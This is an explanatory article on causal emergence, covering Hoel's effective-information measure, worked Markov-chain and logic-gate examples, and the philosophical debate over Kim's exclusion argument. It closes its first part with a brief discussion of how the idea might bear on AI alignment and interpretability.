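# Causal emergence: whether higher-level descriptions carry causal power, and what follows for AI alignment

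## Levels of description and what is at issue

Causal emergence is the claim that a coarse description of a system can capture stronger causal relations than the detailed description on which it depends. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, gave the claim a mathematical form in 2013. The claim addresses an older question. If the facts about a system's smallest parts fix every other fact about it, can a description in terms of larger things, such as temperatures or beliefs, still add anything about what causes what?

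Reductionists usually deny that higher-level descriptions carry causal power. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes this view as a null hypothesis: the microscopic detail already contains all the information, and people use coarser descriptions only because they cannot compute with so much of it. A high-level description is then like a compressed file, which can at best preserve what was in the original. Philosophers have a sharper version, the exclusion argument, which holds that low-level causes already fully produce every effect, so a high-level cause contributes nothing. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* criticizes defenders of emergence for arguments that were often vague, or that showed only that large-scale variables describe a system better, not that they have more causal power.

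Hoel's reply in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) starts from the difference between predicting and causing. He asks what caused a thermostat to read 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, while the exact arrangement of particles was not, since a great many other arrangements would also have given 20°C. He also gives an example about effects. A signal arriving at a neuron may well be sufficient to make it fire, but it is not sufficient to bring about any exact exchange of ions, because of molecular noise.

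### Microscale and macroscale

The microscale is the most detailed description of a system under consideration. For a computer, Hoel takes this to be the hardware circuitry, not the atoms. A macroscale is a coarser description, in which many microstates count as one state, and a coarse-graining is the rule that groups them. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* describes Hoel's example of two groups of ten neurons. When a neuron in group A fires, it usually makes some neuron in group B fire, though which one is unpredictable. At the microscale, the state of A is a string such as 1001110110, with one digit per neuron, and the string that follows in B is close to random. At the macroscale, the state is the number of neurons firing, and six in A very probably leads to six in B.

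Philosophers say that the count supervenes on the string, meaning that fixing everything at the microscale fixes everything at the macroscale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. Her copy is worth less than the original and El Greco did not paint it, so value and authorship do not supervene on the microphysics of the canvas. The arrangement of colours and shapes does, because nobody could change it while leaving every molecule as it was. Supervenience can hold in one direction without holding in the other. A washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but are exactly alike mentally, since neither has a mind, so the physical does not supervene on the mental even if the mental supervenes on the physical.

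Philosophers generally agree that if one set of properties reduces to another, it also supervenes on it. Whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on what reduction means. It is not enough if reduction requires high-level properties to be identical with low-level ones. A defender of high-level causes can therefore accept that the microscale fixes everything and still deny that high-level properties reduce to low-level ones.

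Multiple realisation means that many different microstates can produce one macrostate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* uses the common example of pain: many philosophers have held that physical states with nothing physical in common can all realise the same pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives a less contentious example from software, pointing out that no single physical process occurs in all the hardware that can run a "copy" command.

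In a mathematical model, neither supervenience nor multiple realisation is open to dispute, because a coarse-graining is a function from microstates to macrostates. Each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, which is supervenience, and several microstates may belong to the same macrostate, which is multiple realisation.

### Intervention and observation

Causal claims are about what would happen if someone changed something, and a record of what usually happens can mislead about that. A low thermometer reading is good evidence that a room is cold, but pressing an ice pack against the bulb lowers the reading without cooling the room. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for this kind of intervention, which sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. In their survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) place intervention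 in the middle of Pearl's hierarchy, above association and below counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in an imagined case.

Hoel gives the example of a logic gate that copies its present state into the next moment. If the gate has been at 1 for as long as anyone has watched, observers cannot tell from the record whether its current state depends on its previous one. They could find out by setting it to 0, and separately to 1, and checking the state that follows. When a system's rules are known, as in the models below, researchers can calculate the result of an intervention without carrying it out.

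### The four-state chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state with odds that depend only on its present state. Yuan and colleagues illustrate causal emergence with one that has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 stays at 4. A transition matrix is a table that gives the probability of each next state for each present state:

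| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the result of one intervention, so that the row for state 2 holds the odds after do(state = 2). Now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macrostate A, and leave state 4 by itself as B. To fill in the row for A, set the system to 1, 2 and 3 equally often and add up the chances of landing in each group. (Any other weighting would give the same answer here, because the three rows are identical.)

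| Present macrostate | Next: A | Next: B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 |
| B = {4} | 0 | 1 |

The macroscale description has no randomness. At the microscale, state 1 is not sufficient for state 2, which follows it only a third of the time. It is not necessary either, because states 2 and 3 lead to state 2 just as often. At the macroscale, A is both sufficient and necessary for A to follow, which illustrates the thermostat argument numerically.

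The large table already implies all this. Its first row shows that a system in state 1 will certainly be in state 1, 2 or 3 at the next step, so the small table adds no facts. Hoel accepts that such systems reduce fully to their microscale. He and the sceptics disagree over whether the strength of a causal relation belongs to a scale, so that it can be greater in the small table even though the large table determines everything in it.

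Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight states in 4,140, counting the trivial groupings, but most groupings are poor descriptions. Consider the grouping of four states into {1,2} and {3,4}. From either state in {1,2}, the system stays in {1,2} two times in three. But {3,4} has no single rule, because the system moves to {1,2} two times in three from state 3 and never from state 4. An average of the two probabilities would mislead anyone whose system was in state 4. In his recent work, Hoel tests each grouping for this kind of inconsistency and discards those that fail.

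Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a larger chain of eight states, seven of which mix evenly among themselves. He then generalises it to n states. Each transition among the mixing states has probability 1/(n − 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the two-row table for A and B stays the same. He also gives a version in which the seven rows differ from one another, and the same grouping still scores highest on his measure.

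Physicists often object that noise is only a name for what a model leaves out, and that someone who knew the exact state of the universe would find none. Albantakis told Quanta Magazine that even if this were true, it would leave no way to pick out separate things within the universe. Hoel concedes that causal emergence vanishes if every microstate leads with certainty to a successor that no other microstate leads to, but he adds that few causal models in science look like that. His reply supports the theory more strongly as an account of the models scientists use than as a claim about the world those models describe.

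### Entropy and mutual information

Comparing tables of different sizes requires a unit of uncertainty. Information theory uses the bit, which is the unit of entropy. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. In the chain, the next state has an entropy of log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits) if the present state is 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if it is 4. Both rows of the small table have an entropy of 0.

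Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. Hoel compares a light switch with a dial. If the switch is on and off equally often and the bulb always follows it, switch and bulb share 1 bit. A dial with 256 equally frequent positions, each giving a different brightness, shares 8 bits with its bulb. Both devices are perfectly reliable, so the dial shares more bits only because it has more positions.

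These figures depend on how often the switch is in each position. If it is on 99% of the time, the mutual information in a record of the room drops to about 0.08 bits, even though the wiring has not changed. To avoid this dependence, the first theory of causal emergence uses effective information, which is the mutual information between the present and next state when one sets the present state uniformly at random.

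### Weak, strong and causal emergence

People use "emergence" for claims of very different strength. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this nominal emergence, and it is the least controversial kind.

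A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, but the only way to derive it is to simulate them. The standard example is a computer model of flocking in which each bird follows simple rules of cohesion, alignment and separation. Strong emergence is the bolder idea that some high-level properties do not reduce to the parts and their interactions even in principle. Yuan and colleagues call its existence an open problem because researchers have offered few concrete examples.

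Causal emergence does not need either of these. It can occur in a system that reduces completely to its microscale, so it makes no claim of irreducible properties. Nor does it require that the macroscale be hard to derive, since anyone can work out the table for A and B from the four-state table in a minute. It is a comparison: on some measure of causal strength, a macroscale scores higher than the microscale beneath it. (The phrase has a rival use. In *Reconciling emergences*, Fernando Rosas and colleagues apply it to a relation between a system's parts and features of the whole, which they measure without having to choose a coarse-graining.)

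The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta that he could hardly find anything in an essay of Hoel's that "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with", since everyone moves to higher levels to make predictions and tell useful causal stories. Hoel answered that he had something stronger, a proof that higher scales have more causal influence. The two agree on the arithmetic of the chain. They disagree about whether the measure tracks causal power in the world or only how convenient a description is, and calculation alone cannot settle that.

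Machine learning uses "emergence" in another, largely unrelated sense. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition, on which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% respectively. Later work found that some of these jumps become smooth curves under a more continuous measure of success, though other researchers doubt how general that finding is. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term for cases where good performance goes with a new coarse-grained representation inside the network that makes the microscopic detail unnecessary for prediction. By that standard, a sudden jump in a test score is not evidence of a macroscale, and a macroscale can form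 without any jump.

### Why AI alignment raises the question

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People state those intentions in high-level terms, such as wanting a model to be honest. Training, however, produces numerical weights, and no single weight stands for honesty. If a model is honest, its honesty presumably supervenes on its weights and inputs, and many different sets of weights could make a model equally honest. Krakauer and colleagues quote the AI company Anthropic on "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts". They also argue that high-level descriptions, where a system allows them, give people ways to control it, and that without such descriptions people could influence a system only through its smallest units.

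The label "honest" might group a network's internal states the way A does in the chain, so that every state in the group leads to the same kind of behaviour. Or it might be more like {3,4} and cover states that lead to quite different behaviour, in which case knowing that the label applies would tell a developer little about what the model will do next. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, a preprint funded by the AI company Softmax, Hoel (2025) suggests that his newer theory could help AI safety and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, by analysing deep networks at several scales. This is still a proposal, as the systems he analyses in the preprint are small Markov chains.

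## The exclusion argument against higher-level causes

Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, gives the exclusion argument its standard form. He directs it at mental states, asking how a belief or a pain can have physical effects if physical events already have physical causes. He thinks agency and knowledge both require mental causes, since people act because of what they want, and they learn because objects cause perceptions and old beliefs cause new ones. But the argument uses no special facts about minds, so if it works against beliefs, it seems to work equally well against temperature, or against macrostate A in the four-state chain.

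### From the premises to the conclusion

Kim argues that mental properties can have no effects of their own if four claims are all true:

- Mental properties supervene on physical ones, so that what happens in the body fixes what happens in the mind.
- The physical world is causally closed. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, except in genuine overdetermination, as when two bullets reach a victim's heart together.
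- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties and do not reduce to them.

Suppose a headache causes a wish for aspirin. A brain state P underlies the headache, and a later brain state P* underlies the wish. If P* occurs, the wish must occur too, whatever came before. So the headache could cause the wish only by causing P*. Kim thinks this holds generally, and gives the example that nobody can relieve a headache without doing something to the brain.

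But P also seems to cause P*. P is sufficient for the headache, and the headache is supposed to be sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*. P* then has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, and unless this is overdetermination, one of them must be rejected. It can't be P, because closure requires P* to have a physical cause. Kim concludes that the headache does not cause P*. Brain states cause brain states, and the wish follows the headache without being caused by it, as one shadow of a moving car follows another.

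Kim's inference from P to P*, as he words it, can fail when a system is noisy. If A stands for the headache, state 1 for P and state 2 for P*, then state 1 is sufficient for A, but A is not sufficient for state 2, which follows A only a third of the time. The inference is easy to repair. State 1 already determines the probability of every next state, and adding that the system is in A changes none of these probabilities, so noise alone does not exempt the macroscale from the exclusion argument.

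### Supervenience and closure

Few participants in this debate deny supervenience. Kim points out that even C. D. Broad, a classic early twentieth-century emergentist, accepted it. Closure is easier to doubt. It is weaker than determinism because it allows uncaused physical events, and by itself it does not rule out nonphysical causes. A strong emergentist can reject closure by holding that some particles in brains move in ways that no physical cause accounts for. This is a claim about physics, and it has little appeal without evidence of such movements. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, the philosopher Ned Block (2003) rejects Kim's argument but agrees with him that giving up closure is unacceptable.

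In a mathematical model, supervenience holds by definition, and so does closure, because the transition matrix gives the probability of every possible next state. A defender of causal emergence therefore has to reject either the premise that sufficient causes compete or the premise that higher-level properties are distinct from lower-level ones.

### Whether sufficient causes compete

Stephen Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* uses a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel to show why the exclusion principle is tempting. At dawn a boy stands in his grandparents' cupola and orders the town to wake up. The courthouse clock booms, but its cogwheel and clapper had already guaranteed that, so his order contributed nothing. But earlier physical events also guaranteed that the boy's finger would move as he pointed to the sky, so by the same reasoning his decision to point contributed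 nothing either.

Yablo replies that a decision and its physical base are not separate in the way that a shout and a clock are. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red, round patches. A patch's being red and round is sufficient for a peck, but its redness is still relevant, because being red is part of being red and round. Yablo thinks a mental state is part of its physical base in a similar sense. The base includes everything the mental state requires and adds further detail, as scarlet adds detail to red, so the base can be sufficient for an effect without making the mental state irrelevant.

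*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues, against Yablo, that a mental state is not related to its physical bases as red is related to its shades. One shade of red excludes another, but the paper argues that the physical bases of a mental state need not exclude one another. It adds that a brain state would have to be a more specific version of several different properties at once, which no property can be. Even if these objections succeed against Yablo's account of minds, they do not apply to a coarse-graining, because its microstates exclude one another and each belongs to only one macrostate.

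Block attacks the exclusion principle more directly. He suspects that it appeals to people because of a metaphor in which the physical cause does all the work and leaves none for anything else. If there are causal laws at several levels, each can specify a sufficient cause, and there is no fixed amount of work to divide among them. Kim had argued that two sufficient causes would put closure at risk, because if the physical cause were absent and everything else were as similar as possible, the mental cause would produce a physical effect that had no physical cause.

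Block answers that the most similar world may be one in which the mental state has a slightly different physical base. If Cain had spent ten years eating the same kinds of food made of different molecules, his hands would have been made of different molecules, and he would still have strangled Abel. When a state is multiply realisable, there is usually a similar world in which it has another base, so the breach of closure that Kim imagines does not arise.

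### Proportionality and the pigeon

If redness and scarletness can both be sufficient, the question remains which is the better candidate for the cause. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) recounts the example Yablo used to introduce his answer in 1992. A pigeon named Sophie pecks only at red targets, and she pecks when shown a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's redness caused her to peck and its scarletness did not, because scarlet is too specific when any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

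His definition relies on one candidate cause "screening off" another. Redness screens off scarletness from the peck if Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red without being scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more specific state that contains it, and is not screened off by any less specific state it contains. Redness passes both tests. She would have pecked at a crimson target, so the exact shade was unnecessary, and she would have ignored a blue one, so being coloured was not enough. A pain passes in the same way if the person would still have winced had a somewhat different brain state underlain the pain.

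Some groups of brain states can be identified only by a higher-level description. Yablo borrows a case from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. In Quine's view, the brain states that would count as wanting to be on that roof are too varied for any manageable anatomical description to pick out, even for someone who knew everything about cats. Yet if the cat had been in a different one of these states, it would still have ended up on the roof.

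Proportionality compares a cause only with more and less specific versions of itself. Yablo warns against a stronger rule that would require a cause to beat every rival candidate of any kind. Treating each comparison as a coin toss, he calculates a 56% chance that neither of two candidates would qualify, and a 98% chance that none of five would. He admits the calculation is crude, but it shows how quickly an overly strict test would leave events with no causes.

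The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober think that even the modest rule is mistaken, because causal claims carry an implied contrast. Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than green, not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. Once the contrast is clear, it isn't false to say that the exact shade caused her to peck.

Laura Franklin-Hall raises a related objection to the philosopher James Woodward's version of proportionality, which says that changes in a cause should correspond to changes in its effect. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "green" corresponds to pecking and not pecking just as closely as one with the values "red" and "not red". Requiring the values to cover every possibility would rule out the pair of scarlet and green. But if Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin, the best-matched cause would be "a red target or a tickle", which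 nobody would offer as an explanation. These objections leave redness a cause, so they do not restore Kim's conclusion, but they show that proportionality favours the higher level only once someone has chosen the alternatives.

### When a macro cause excludes its realiser

Christian List and Peter Menzies treat causation as difference-making in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008). Roughly, X causes Y if Y would occur whenever X did in circumstances close to the actual ones, and would not occur if X did not. On this account, whether the exclusion principle holds is contingent, because it depends on what would happen in nearby alternatives. Three variations on the pigeon example show how this can change.

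Suppose Sophie pecks at a scarlet card in a laboratory that has cards in many shades. If the card had not been scarlet, it might easily have been crimson, and she would still have pecked. Red therefore makes the difference rather than scarlet, so the higher-level cause excludes its own realiser. Suppose another pigeon pecks only at scarlet. It would not have pecked at a slightly different red, so redness is not enough, and the lower-level property excludes the higher-level one, as Kim would expect. Finally, suppose Sophie's laboratory has only scarlet and green cards. If the card had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and she would not have pecked. Both red and scarlet make the difference, so neither excludes the other.

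A macro cause excludes the micro state that realises it when a different realiser could easily have been present instead and the effect would have been the same. Philosophers call such causal relations realisation-insensitive. Macrostate A is an example if the effect is that the system remains in A, because states 1, 2 and 3 all equally lead to that effect.

If mental properties exclude their physical realisers, however, physical states lose effects that closure seems to guarantee them. *Contrastive mental causation* raises this problem and solves it with a contrastive theory of causation, on which a mental property and its realiser can both cause the same physical effect without troublesome overdetermination. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds two problems with List and Menzies's account and develops one closer to Yablo's that still recognises proportional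 causes at higher levels. Another response is that closure concerns sufficient causes, and scarlet remains sufficient for Sophie's peck even where it does not make the difference.

Kim would not accept difference-making as a substitute for production. He says that mental causation concerns causation as generation, in which a cause actually produces its effect. A cause can produce an effect without making a difference to whether it happens. If a thrown stone breaks a window that a second stone would have broken a moment later, the first stone produced the break, although the window would have broken anyway. Kim takes such cases as evidence that production is closer to the core idea of causation. They show that causation is more than simple dependence, but not that every useful causal claim is about production.

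### Intervening on a macro property

Woodward's interventionist theory explains difference-making in terms of experiments. X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while the other relevant variables stay fixed. Higher-level causes seem to fit this definition easily. For example, a doctor who relieves a patient's pain also stops the wincing, even if she doesn't know which neurons were involved.

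The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that the theory's own rules undermine this result. A proper intervention on X must affect Y only through X, since otherwise an experimenter could not tell what caused the change. If a headache pill also contained caffeine, a trial of the pill would not show whether the painkiller made people more alert. But whatever changes a headache also changes the brain state beneath it, and that brain state affects the wincing by a separate route. Supervenience makes it impossible to change the headache while holding the brain state fixed. On a strict reading of the rules, then, nobody can properly intervene on a headache, so interventionists have no grounds for calling it a cause.

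Woodward responded by exempting supervenience bases from the rule that other variables must be held fixed. Experimenters control for other variables to exclude independent influences, and the physical base of a headache is not independent of it. Baumgartner replied that, with this exemption, every experiment would come out the same whether the headache caused the wincing or merely accompanied a brain state that did.

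Baumgartner's answer is a serious problem for anyone who believes in a causal power additional to those of the base. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know which variable to change in order to change an outcome. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, draws a similar line in his discussion of Hoel. Any intervention on a macroscale is at the same time an intervention on the microscale, and he concludes that interventionism supports higher-level causal explanations without establishing new causal powers. (Different ways of producing one macrostate may also have different effects, which makes some interventions ambiguous.)

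### Whether causal powers drain away

Kim's reasoning may prove too much. Mental properties supervene on neural ones, neural properties on biochemical ones, and biochemical properties on atomic and subatomic ones. If the causal powers of each level belong instead to the level below, all causation drains down to fundamental physics. If there is no fundamental level, because matter divides without end and has different properties at each stage, the draining never stops and nothing causes anything.

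Block claims only that physicists have not ruled out the possibility that matter has no bottom level. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that the company owes no damages, because whether cancer ever causes death depends on an unsettled question in particle physics. Everyone should reject this argument, and Block thinks they should reject the exclusion principle with it. He distinguishes the lawyer's argument from ordinary scepticism, such as the claim that cancer causes death only if the world is more than five seconds old, because whether matter has a bottom level is an open scientific question and whether the world is that old is not. Infinite divisibility would not undermine the evidence that cancer kills. Block notes that before the atomic theory, educated people reputedly thought that matter was infinitely divisible, and they still believed in causes.

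Kim replies, in part, that causal power does not drain from larger things to smaller ones. Socrates's pain and the neural properties underlying it are both properties of Socrates, so no power passes from him to his molecules. Block accepts this but thinks it helps little, because Socrates's mental properties would still lose their causal powers to his physical ones.

Kim has a better reply, which gives up the premise that higher-level properties are distinct from lower-level ones. Some properties of a whole consist in its having certain parts in a certain arrangement. If being water is the same thing as being made of H2O, then whatever one causes, the other causes too, so they don't compete. Kim extends this to the mind through what he calls functional reduction, which defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects and then finds the physical state that fills that role in a given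 creature. Each instance of the mental state is identical with an instance of the physical state and has all of its causal powers. He thinks this works for beliefs and intentions but not for the felt quality of experience.

Multiple realisation makes identity harder to maintain. Different physical states may fill the role of a belief in humans and in Martians, so Kim treats them as different properties with different powers and denies that belief in general has any causal unity. Block offers rigidity as a counterexample. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, and they deform and break differently, but both obey the same laws of motion as long as they stay rigid. This suggests that one property with several compositions can take part in one causal law. Temperature similarly appears to have different realisers in solids, gases and plasmas. Block concludes that Kim needs a reason to split such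 properties, and that wanting to solve the problem of mental causation is not enough, because accepting causes at many levels would also solve it.

Kim also remarks that there is no reason to count two realisers as distinct if they do not differ causally. This raises a problem for the simplest illustrations of causal emergence. In the four-state chain, states 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same states with the same odds, and the same states lead to each of them. A critic could say that the large table lists one state three times. Hoel's version in which the rows differ avoids this objection and better tests whether a macrostate can have a causal role that its varied realisers share.

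### Downward causation

Donald Campbell coined the term "downward causation" in 1974 for the influence of a higher level on the parts beneath it, as when a decision moves the molecules in an arm. Kim's argument implies that every higher-level cause works downwards, since a headache can bring about a wish only by changing the brain. This is harmless on a modest reading. In the four-state chain, setting the system to A instead of B raises the chance that state 2 comes next from 0 to 1/3. The change in the macrostate has this microscale effect through states 1, 2 and 3, each of which already has a 1/3 chance of leading to state 2.

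A stronger version says that higher-level states make the parts deviate from the microscale rules. This would violate closure, and causal emergence does not require it, because the small macroscale table does not change any entry in the large microscale one. If macrostates could override the microscale rules, the large table would be wrong, and the two tables would no longer describe the same system.

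*A Simple Hierarchical Causality Primer* (Gebbie, 2026) treats top-down causation as a separate question from causal emergence. It defines top-down causation as something with a higher-level role restricting the transitions that lower-level parts can make. For instance, a regulator who suspends trading changes what every trader in the market can do next, whereas grouping the traders into a market average does not. Gebbie also proves that two microstates with the same average can face different restrictions, so states that look the same in a summary can differ causally.

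His version need not conflict with closure, because the regulator is also physical. A microscale description that included her would represent the suspension as another set of transitions.

### Degrees of difference-making

It is hard to see how production could come in degrees. A particular stone either broke the window or did not. Difference-making does come in degrees, because an intervention can change the probability of an effect by a lot or a little. A simple measure subtracts the chance of the effect under some alternative from its chance under the cause. Here are the results for the four-state chain, where the effect is that the next state lies in A:

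| Set the system to | Alternative | Chance of effect under the cause | Chance under the alternative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4, equally often | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| State 1 | State 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows express the pigeon example in numbers. State 1 is sufficient for the effect, but it makes less difference than A does, because two of the three alternatives would have produced the same effect. The last row does the same for Franklin-Hall's objection. If state 4 is the only alternative, as in a laboratory with only scarlet and green cards, the macroscale no longer has an advantage.

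Philosophers have begun to look for measures of this kind. Practically everyone accepts that higher-level explanations are convenient. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, asks whether they can also be better for reasons unrelated to human limits. Hoel claims that his measure shows they can, and even that it reverses the exclusion argument. Kim could accept every figure in the table and reply that none of them concerns production. Those who take difference-making to be a kind of causation must still justify which alternatives they choose and how much weight they give each one. The first theory of causal emergence gives every state equal weight.

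## Effective information and the first theory of causal emergence

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) score each description of a system by its effective information (EI). If a macroscale scores higher than the microscale, the difference is the amount of causal emergence, in bits.

### How to calculate EI

To find the EI of a system with n states, a researcher sets it to each state equally often and records the odds of every next state. Hoel compares this to a randomised trial, in which the treatment a patient gets does not depend on the patient's history. EI is the mutual information between cause and effect:

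EI = H(effects) − average H(effects given the cause)

For a macroscale, the researcher sets each macrostate equally often, dividing those interventions equally among its microstates. The researcher repeats the calculation for every possible grouping and picks the one with the highest EI.

The same quantity splits into factors:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism measures how certain the effect is, given the cause. It equals 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state leads to all states with equal probability. Degeneracy measures how much different causes lead to the same effects. It equals 0 if all next states are equally common over the whole experiment, and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Each measure is 1 minus the ratio of an entropy to log₂ n. Determinism uses the average entropy of the effect given the cause, and degeneracy uses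 the overall entropy of the effects.

Hoel and his co-authors call the difference between determinism and degeneracy "effectiveness". It reaches 1 only if each state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. Someone who knew the present state of such a system could work out its entire past and future. The factor log₂ n measures size, so Hoel's dial scores higher than his equally reliable light switch.

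| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | EI (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four states, each moving to a different one | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four states, all moving to the same one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Four states, each moving anywhere with equal odds | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The four-state chain | 0.41 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| The chain grouped into A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The four-state chain at every scale

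If a researcher sets the four-state chain to each of its states with probability 1/4, each state also has probability 1/4 of coming next, so the effects have an entropy of 2 bits. The next state has log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty after state 1, 2 or 3, and none after state 4. Subtracting the average uncertainty from the entropy gives an EI of 2 − 0.75 × log₂ 3, or 0.81 bits.

State 4 contributes 2 bits to this average because setting the system to 4 changes the odds of the next state a great deal, while states 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.42 bits each. Although these three lead to the same next states, the chain's degeneracy is 0. Their overlap comes entirely from noise, so the formula already counts it as low determinism.

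The grouping into A and B has an EI of 1 bit, so the gain is 0.19 bits. Moving to the macroscale lowers EI by 0.41 bits because there are fewer states, but raises it by 0.59 bits because the transitions become reliable.

Most other groupings do badly. Here are the results for all 15:

| Grouping | Number of such groupings | EI (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1,2,3} and {4} | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two of states 1, 2 and 3 together, the rest separate | 3 | 0.92 |
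| Every state separate (the microscale) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs, such as {1,2} and {3,4} | 3 | 0.08 |
| State 4 with one other state, the rest separate | 3 | 0.07 |
| State 4 with two other states, the last one separate | 3 | 0.01 |
| All four states together | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the fourteen coarser descriptions score close to zero because they group state 4 with states that behave quite differently. Removing detail therefore does not always increase EI.

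A macroscale can have higher EI than its microscale even when the grouped states are not duplicates of one another, as a critic might say states 1, 2 and 3 are. In one version of Hoel's eight-state chain, the seven mixing states have different transition probabilities. The microscale EI is then 0.81 bits, compared with just over half a bit when the seven rows are identical, because the system's next state now depends somewhat on which of the seven it is in. Grouping the seven states discards those differences, but the macroscale EI is still 1 bit.

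### Circuits of logic gates

The 2013 paper tests the theory on small circuits. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), reprints the paper with its supplement. The first circuit has four AND gates. Each gate should turn on only if both its inputs are on, but noise sometimes causes errors. The circuit has 16 states, so its EI could be as high as 4 bits, but it is only 1.15 bits.

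In the macroscale description, the gates form two pairs, and a pair is "on" if both its gates are on and "off" otherwise. EI rises to 1.55 bits because the increase in determinism, from 0.34 to 0.78, outweighs the drop from 16 states to 4. The theory does not allow a grouping that depends on which gate of a pair is on, since that would carry microscale detail into the macroscale.

Another circuit has no noise and consists of six AND gates, arranged in a ring of three pairs. Both gates in a pair take their inputs from the previous pair, so they turn on together if both gates of that pair are on, and are off otherwise. If a researcher sets all 64 states of the circuit equally often, each pair turns on a quarter of the time. A yes-or-no event with those odds has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the three pairs give an EI of 2.43 bits.

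At the macroscale, each pair copies the pair before it. The researcher sets each pair to "on" half the time, so each carries a full bit and EI is 3 bits. The whole gain comes from removing degeneracy, which was 0.59 at the microscale. This example is relevant to the objection that noise is just whatever a model leaves out, because the microscale here leaves nothing out and the macroscale still has higher EI.

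The supplement to the paper describes a circuit in which grouping lowers EI. Nine simple deterministic gates together work as one exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The nine gates have an EI of 7.43 bits, while a description of the circuit as a single exclusive-or gate with its inputs and output has 2 bits. The microscale has little degeneracy to remove (0.17), so grouping loses 5.43 bits. The paper's term for this is causal reduction. Most engineers would still prefer to think of the circuit as one gate, so EI evidently doesn't just measure how convenient a description is.

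Groupings can also combine time steps. In one example, two neuron-like elements respond to a burst of two spikes with another burst of two spikes. The system's EI is only 0.16 bits when measured over one time step, because a burst can't be identified from a single step. EI rises to 1.38 bits when measured over two steps, and to 2 bits when each pair of steps is treated as either "burst" or "no burst".

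Searching every possible grouping is infeasible for a brain or any other large system. One suggested shortcut uses the fact that a macroscale with m states can never have an EI above log₂ m bits. If the microscale's EI is already above 1 bit, no grouping into two states can exceed it.

### When a macroscale can score higher

Every grouping reduces the number of states, so EI can rise only if effectiveness rises enough to compensate. EI cannot rise in a deterministic system where no two states lead to the same next state. Such a system already has an effectiveness of 1 and an EI of log₂ n, the maximum for n states, so any description with fewer states must have a lower EI. Causal emergence therefore requires noise or convergence at the microscale.

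These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Hoel points out that a noisy system shows no gain if it is symmetric, meaning that every state has the same set of transition probabilities in some order, and all next states are equally common overall. For example, suppose four states form a ring, and each has an even chance of staying put or moving one step clockwise. The EI is 1 bit. Grouping neighbours into two pairs lowers it to 0.19 bits, and no other grouping raises it above 1 bit.

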